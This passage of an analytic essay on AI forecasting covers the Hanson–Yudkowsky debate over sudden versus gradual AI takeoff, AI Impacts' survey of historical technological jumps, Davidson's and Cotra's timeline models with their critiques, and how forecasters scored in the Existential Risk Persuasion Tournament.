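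Hanson also expected inequality. He thought the next growth mode would come from brain emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains, made from scans detailed enough for the models to behave as the originals would. In the IEEE Spectrum article he foresaw "winner-take-all effects" among emulations, perhaps with trillions of copies of a few very docile people. But the winners would be the people whose minds sold best, and they would work in an economy with many owners.

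### The argument over abstractions

Yudkowsky questioned the growth modes themselves in *The Weak Inside View*, posted on 18 November 2008. His example was Moore's law, the steady doubling of the computing power that a given sum buys. He accepted extending the trend from 2008 to 2015, but not past the arrival of superintelligent machines, because human engineers had produced it by thinking at human speed. If minds that ran a million times faster took over the engineering, progress ought to speed up, though he could not say by how much. He then asked why Hanson's past transitions had occurred, and whether the same causes were still at work. Without an answer, he thought, the projection was interesting but nobody should be surprised if it failed, just as a long rise in house prices had not guaranteed that they would keep rising.

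He wondered how well his own method had done in past cases where it conflicted with simple extrapolation, and couldn't think of any. His preference for reasoning from causes therefore has no track record, at least on problems of this kind.

Hanson replied the next day in *Abstraction, Not Analogy*. He objected to dividing deep causes from surface similarities, since any way of thinking about a thing leaves out most of its details. Someone working out how hard a hammer hits needs its length and the mass of its head, but its color and texture are not superficial to someone deciding whether it would look good on a wall. He concluded that people should ask which abstractions are useful for the question at hand. For the creation of machine minds, he proposed the abstractions economists use to study innovation and growth, and in those terms the arrivals of humans, farming and industry were relevantly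 similar.

In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky answered that Hanson had skipped the hard part, which was justifying why he grouped these events together. Someone can predict that Socrates will die of hemlock because other people who drank it died, or because of what one of its chemicals does to nerves and muscles. The second prediction would be possible even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock. Yudkowsky wrote that to put brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under the one word "singularity" was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". He thought the choice of grouping already depended on a view about causes, which Hanson should state and defend.

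Hanson said that his abstractions came from the study of economic growth, where thousands of researchers had vetted them over decades, and were "not just some arbitrary list of prior events". Yudkowsky had worked out his own, and few other people had used them. This is a fair point in Hanson's favor, but it helps him least on transitions between eras, where he most needs support, because economists have had plenty of data on growth within the industrial era and very little on how one era gives way to another. Hanson himself wrote in 2008 that we do not understand the industrial revolution well or know exactly why it happened.

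Later work on growth supplies some of the causes that Yudkowsky asked for. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes a loop in which more ideas bring more output, which supports more people, who have more ideas. The growth rate keeps rising while the loop holds. The loop broke around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer, and the growth rate has been roughly constant since about 1900. AI that could replace human workers and researchers might close the loop again, because more output would pay for more AI. This is a reason to expect faster growth that does not depend on counting past eras. If the growth rate rose smoothly until 1880, Hanson's three ratios have no special meaning. The argument does not settle whether one system or the whole economy would do the growing.

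### A search for sudden jumps

Forecasters can also use history to ask how often technologies leap ahead of their own trends. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, spent several years on this question. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of a message across the Atlantic.

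The size of a jump was measured as the number of years the advance would have taken at the old rate, minus the years it actually took. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives suspension bridges as an example. Between 1826 and 1929, the longest span grew from 176 to 564 meters, or 3.8 meters a year. In 1931, the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 meters. That increase would have taken over 130 years at the old rate but took two, a jump of about 130 years.

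This works only if there is a clear trend to measure the jump against. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. Measured against constant or exponential growth, it arrived about 400 years early. But an accelerating curve fits the record of British warships better, and against that curve it was 11 to 13 years early. The researchers therefore also judged whether each jump was a clear break with an established trend. They found jumps of a century or more in 15 of the 38 trends, and 12 of those had clear jumps of that size. Ten events accounted for all of these clear jumps, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph and the Pyramid of Djoser.

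AI Impacts (2019) describes its result as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends, so it does not show that about a third of technologies make such a leap. The researchers were looking for jumps. They asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, searched for images of abrupt graphs, and gathered about ninety suggestions, many of which they never examined. Some of the trends also run for centuries or millennia, which makes jumps much rarer per year than per trend. Large, clear jumps came about once in every thousand years of trend.

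Nuclear weapons are an example in Yudkowsky's favor. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, says that explosives went from about half the power of TNT to twice its power in roughly a thousand years, and that the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful, weight for weight. These weapons used a newly discovered source of energy, so nobody could have predicted the jump by extending the earlier trend, but a physicist who understood fission had reason to expect something like it. Grace makes a similar point about the first intercontinental missile, in 1957. An unpowered missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so anyone who saw rockets improving faster than planes could have predicted a sudden jump in the speed record.

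The study supports Hanson just as much. Although it was designed to find jumps, it found none of more than ten years' progress in the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. It also found none in AlexNet, the 2012 program famous for its advance in recognizing images, although there were only two earlier years to compare it with. A big lead on one measure also may not be worth much, as with the *Great Eastern*, which ran at a loss for years. World economic growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003, a period that included the intercontinental missile and a leap in superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance.

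According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the record temperature had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year before a new material put it 140 years ahead of that trend in 1987. Afterwards it rose by 5.7 degrees a year, about 14 times as fast. Grace remarks that a jump is often just the start of a faster trend, which is much like one of Hanson's transitions on a small scale.

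### The two predictions in 2026

Hanson did not come to accept foom. In later writing, he described his main criticism of AI risk discussions in much the same terms as in 2008, saying that people accept the abstractions others propose without vetting them enough.

Neither man's prediction has come true as of December 2026. The world economy is still growing by a few percent a year. Several companies are competing to build the strongest AI, and no system is far ahead of the others.

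In Hanson's second model, industry draws level with the older economy in 2020. The growth rate at that point is the average of the two modes' rates, which gives a doubling time of about 12 or 13 years. Open Philanthropy reports that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is a doubling time of about 19 years. This slower growth is evidence against the model that produced the "1-2 weeks" figure, though it does not rule out a later transition.

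Ordinary growth today is weak evidence about whether such a transition is coming. In Hanson's sketch of one, the change first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises that year's growth rate by 6% of its previous value. The year before, the effect is under 0.4%. Yudkowsky also allowed for a quiet beginning when he described the progress of a self-improving AI in 2008 as flat below some threshold and explosive above it.

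The close competition among AI companies fits Hanson's view somewhat better, since he argued that shared information would keep the leaders from pulling away. But rivals could also stay close until one crossed Yudkowsky's threshold. If the leading developers still stayed close when AI systems were doing most of the work of improving AI, it would be hard to keep expecting foom.

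## Forecasts of AI: priors, biological anchors and scored predictions

Hanson's growth modes give some indication of how fast the next transition would be, but little of when it would come. In 2020 and 2021, two researchers at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on AI risk, tried to estimate when AI would match human workers. Tom Davidson deliberately left out almost everything people knew about AI, while Ajeya Cotra based a detailed model on a comparison with the human brain. In 2022, a forecasting tournament collected shorter-range predictions about AI, and its organizers have since scored some of them.

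### Davidson's forecast from 1956

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, took what he called an outside view of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be developed. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, for no more money. He imagined someone isolated since AI research began in 1956, who hears each year how much effort is going into the field and that it has not yet produced AGI. He then asked what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036. Hanson was one of the reviewers.

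In the simplest version, each year of research is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster chooses p, the chance of success in the first year. After n years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 1/p).

Suppose p is 1/300. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance for 2021 was 1/364. If 2021 also failed, the chance for 2022 was 1/365, and so on. The chance of failing in all 16 years up to 2036 is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%. If p is 1/100, the chance is 16/179, or 8.9%.

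The 64 failures have little effect on the forecast. Without them, a p of 1/300 would have given about 5% for a 16-year period. The forecast depends mostly on the choice of p. An older rule, from the mathematician Laplace, sets p at 1/2. That gives 20% by 2036, but it also implies that AI researchers in 1956 had a 91% chance of succeeding within ten years.

Davidson used four reference classes to choose p. The last column below applies the rule to each of them.

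| Reference class | Value of p | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (conservative) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 4% to 12% |
| Transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | under 1/100 | under 9% |
| Inventions that transformed work and society | under 1/130 | under 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | about 6% |

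Davidson thought the first class the most relevant. He listed 11 scientific and technological achievements, which took a median of 75 years, and then lowered his conservative estimate because the list left out failures. He would have accepted a p as low as 1/3000 for this class, which lowers the chance by 2036 to 0.5%. So people who agree on the reference class can still make estimates that differ by a factor of more than twenty. He had the best data on mathematical conjectures, but doubted that solving one is much like building AGI. For inventions that transformed society, he assumed two past cases and admitted that there might be none on the scale of AGI.

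The result also depends on how a trial is defined. If a trial is a fixed percentage increase in research effort instead of a year, a p equivalent to 1/300 a year gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. If it is a fixed increase in the computing power used to train AI, the chance is 15%. Both inputs were growing quickly, so these definitions allow more trials before 2036 than counting years does. Davidson averaged the three versions, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and got about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

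Davidson showed what several reference classes implied, called all the arguments from them "fairly weak", and gave readers a tool for entering their own numbers. This is a better way to handle competing classes than the "reference class tennis" of 2009. But none of the classes comes close to meeting Yudkowsky's "same barrel" condition, and averaging them does not change that.

Davidson posted a summary, *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, on the Effective Altruism Forum. In reply to readers there, he conceded that knowing AGI had not arrived might have made his range for p too conservative. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a later analysis of the method, saw no clear sense in which AI research had a "first trial" and called the approach "useless".

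A more serious limitation, which Davidson acknowledged, is that the method ignores how close AI has come to AGI and how fast it is improving. Every year without AGI counts as a failure, even a year in which AI improves enormously. If AGI has not arrived by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6%, partly because fewer years remain. Lowering the estimate this way may be reasonable for someone isolated since 1956, but other people have seen what AI can do. By 2023 Davidson had built a different model that used evidence about computing power and about AI speeding up its own development. Its median date for AGI was 2043.

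### Cotra's biological anchors

In her 2020 report, Cotra tried to estimate when developers would be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much computation the training would take, using several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The main anchors start from the computing power of a human brain, which she used to estimate the size of a comparable neural network and the number of examples it would need to learn from. That number depends on whether the AI must plan seconds or years ahead. The most extreme anchor adds up the computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution.

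Cotra took a weighted average of the anchors and projected when developers could pay for that much computation as chips got cheaper, budgets grew and algorithms improved. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten blog post *Biological Anchors* summarizes the results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Yudkowsky (2021) replied with another dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. It begins in 1988 with Hans Moravec, who estimated that a brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second, expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010, and predicted strong AI around then. The supercomputers arrived in 2008, but strong AI did not. Yudkowsky explains this by arguing that the computing power AGI needs depends on how much people know about building minds. That knowledge grows over time, but nobody can graph it or say how much computation a given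 amount of it saves.

Yudkowsky therefore thought a brain's computation was the wrong number to use. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody expects AGI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People find that comparison silly because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. He argued that if they knew as much about how brains and future AIs use computation, they would find Cotra's comparison silly too.

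Another character in the dialogue, Humbali, argues for "the outside view, and reference class forecasting". He calls Moravec's figure a base rate and says that anyone unsure of their own model should move towards it. When the figure fails, he adopts the next biological estimate as his new base rate. Yudkowsky applies his 2010 argument to this case, answering that two things must be "sufficiently similar" before one can supply a base rate for the other, and that evolution producing a brain is too unlike people building an AI.

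The 20-watt example seems to me weaker than the rest. Progress in AI has followed computing power closely, which is a reason to measure computation but not the wattage of one machine. But this shows only that more computation helps, not that AI will match people once it has used as much computation as some biological process did.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, thought Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of the estimate. Karnofsky valued it as a rough upper limit, reasoning that by the time developers can afford a wasteful method that would probably work, somebody will probably have succeeded with that method or a cheaper one. Cotra had made the same argument in her report, but she used her median as a central estimate because she also saw reasons it might be too low.

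Yudkowsky had anticipated this defense. An upper limit requires a method that works, and he suspected that GPT-type language models would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, no matter how much computation they used. Karnofsky thought something close to existing methods probably would work. AI models have since gone far beyond GPT-3, but through new training methods as well as more computation. Yudkowsky's guess was about the architecture and techniques of the time.

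Karnofsky also pointed out that much of Yudkowsky's case was an argument from a reference class. Yudkowsky had cited "Platt's Law", a half-joking rule that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away, and observed that Cotra's median was thirty years away. Karnofsky thought that past forecasts fitted the rule poorly, and that Moravec's forecast, with a range of 2010 to 2020, looked impressive beside the usual assumption that AI was nowhere close. The objection has some force, but Yudkowsky did not treat the failed forecasts as decisive. His character says they justify "defeasible skepticism, but not invincible skepticism", about as much weight as Kahneman would give a loosely similar class.

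### Whether the anchors are a reference class

Kokotajlo found Cotra's model described both as an outside view and as an inside view. It is mostly an inside view, since it explains AI progress by its causes and projects each of them forward. It uses the brain only to set one number, the amount of computation required. As a reference class, the brain has a single member, so it gives no distribution of outcomes.

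One could still look for a proper reference class behind the biological anchors. In December 2025, a commenter on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) traced the argument to comparisons between things that evolved and things that people built. If human designs lag behind natural ones by about the same factor in many fields, the brain is some guide to AI. The commenter thought the support for this "very small and fragile". It would be stronger with more pairs to compare, a fixed rule for choosing what to measure, and a check that the gap was also constant in 1950 and 2000. The commenter still defended the anchors as a poor way to predict AI but better than the others people had tried.

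### What went wrong with the forecast

None of Cotra's forecast dates has passed, but people can already check her inputs. Alexander did so in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), using data from the research group Epoch. Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computation were close, but she greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and they became about three times as efficient. Altogether, the effective computation available for training grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she forecast. A trillion-fold increase would therefore take 12 years at the actual rate, rather than 22 at hers.

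Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one study of image-recognition programs, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to between two and three years because she thought researchers could improve a narrow, well-defined task more easily than a general one. Later research found much slower progress on easy tasks than on hard ones, and the level of performance in that study was easy to reach by then. So a poor comparison did distort the forecast, but it was a comparison between algorithms, used to set one input to a causal model. Her judgment-based adjustment then made the estimate worse, because even the unadjusted figure, a gain of about 70% a year, would have been far too low.

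In his dialogue, Yudkowsky had attacked Cotra's assumption about how quickly algorithms improve. If they improved as slowly as she thought, he argued, researchers with only the techniques of 2006 could have built a professional-level Go program by using 8 to 16 times as much computation as AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players. He found this absurd. He needed only some knowledge of how the field had changed to make this argument, and he was right that the assumption was weak.

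Alexander thought most of Cotra's approach had held up. When the analyst John Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's 2023 model, which extends hers, the date for AGI moved to 2030. The strangest anchors hardly mattered because the very high and very low ones cancelled out, although Alexander couldn't tell whether that was good design or luck. He also thought Yudkowsky had been right to expect AI well before 2050. Yudkowsky had reasoned that either existing methods would succeed quickly or researchers would find new ones, and Alexander thought the existing methods had succeeded.

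*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026) is harsher. It argues that because nematode worms account for over 90% of the computation in the evolutionary anchor, Cotra should have realised that the number had nothing to do with how people evolved. If an economist allowed for the return of Christ at one end of a growth forecast and the arrival of generous aliens at the other, the two might cancel out, but one would still distrust the middle estimate. The essay also counts the newer models that do extra computation while answering a question as just the kind of change Yudkowsky expected. A reader objected that this extra computation soon costs more than hiring people, so it could not replace growth in training for long.

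I find the criticism of the averaging convincing, because averaging helps when each estimate is a reasonable attempt at the same quantity, and the estimate based on worms was not. Yudkowsky had not said how big a change would count as a new paradigm, so both sides can interpret the record in their favor. Later forecasters have mostly kept the arithmetic but stopped using the biological comparisons. For instance, the model behind *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimates the computation needed to automate programming from the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can already complete.

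### A tournament with scores

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters, who had top accuracy records in earlier tournaments, and experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. They answered 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports how they did on the 38 whose answers were known by mid-2025. Both groups had expected much less progress in AI than occurred. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the actual result.

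| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

On the climate questions, both groups were too optimistic, but the experts more so, so this table alone doesn't show that experts should be trusted over generalists. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, where superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields the superforecasters expected less change than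 the experts did, which made them less accurate about AI and more accurate about these two technologies.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median forecast of all participants was much better than most individual ones, but it did not beat the rule that extended the trend. These results are only limited evidence for the outside view, because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules are hard to beat on those.

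The scores also don't measure the outside view against the inside view, because nobody told participants which to use. Superforecasters have a reputation for starting from base rates, but they also read the experts' arguments and worked in teams with the experts. Anyone who underestimated the general pace of progress in language models was likely to get all four AI forecasts wrong, so the four results are weaker evidence than four independent mistakes would be.

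The participants' written reasons show that they used a mix of methods. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) collects the teams' arguments about when advanced AI would arrive. Some who expected it soon pointed to 78 years of improvement in data processing. Others objected that their colleagues relied too much on the recent past and should take a longer view. Both groups appealed to history but disagreed about which part of it to use. Teams also argued about causes, such as whether larger models would keep improving and whether a war might start an arms race. Several cited Cotra's report.

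Hadshar also replaced some of the inputs to Cotra's model with the superforecasters' predictions, but kept Cotra's estimate of the computation required. This gave about a 20% chance that developers could afford transformative AI by 2050, compared with Cotra's 46%. People who accept the same biological comparison can therefore still disagree widely. Forecasts also varied with the wording of the question. In a survey after the tournament, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years.

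The institute has since run a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In results from February 2026, the superforecasters this time expected the fastest progress: their median forecast was that AI would beat a superforecaster benchmark by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) adds that many superforecasters did not think beating the benchmark would mean much. The human scores date from 2024, many questions concern weather, sports and financial data, and so many AI systems enter that one might win by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in this interpretation, but the objections are specific enough to check.

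Accuracy on the 38 questions is also little help in deciding whose forecasts of catastrophe to believe, because the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' scores and their beliefs about long-term risks. In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that human extinction caused by AI has no reference class, because nothing similar enough has happened before. Yudkowsky had said much the same of self-improving AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should not base policy on anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction. Their argument counts against confident predictions of doom, including Yudkowsky's, as much as against confident reassurance.
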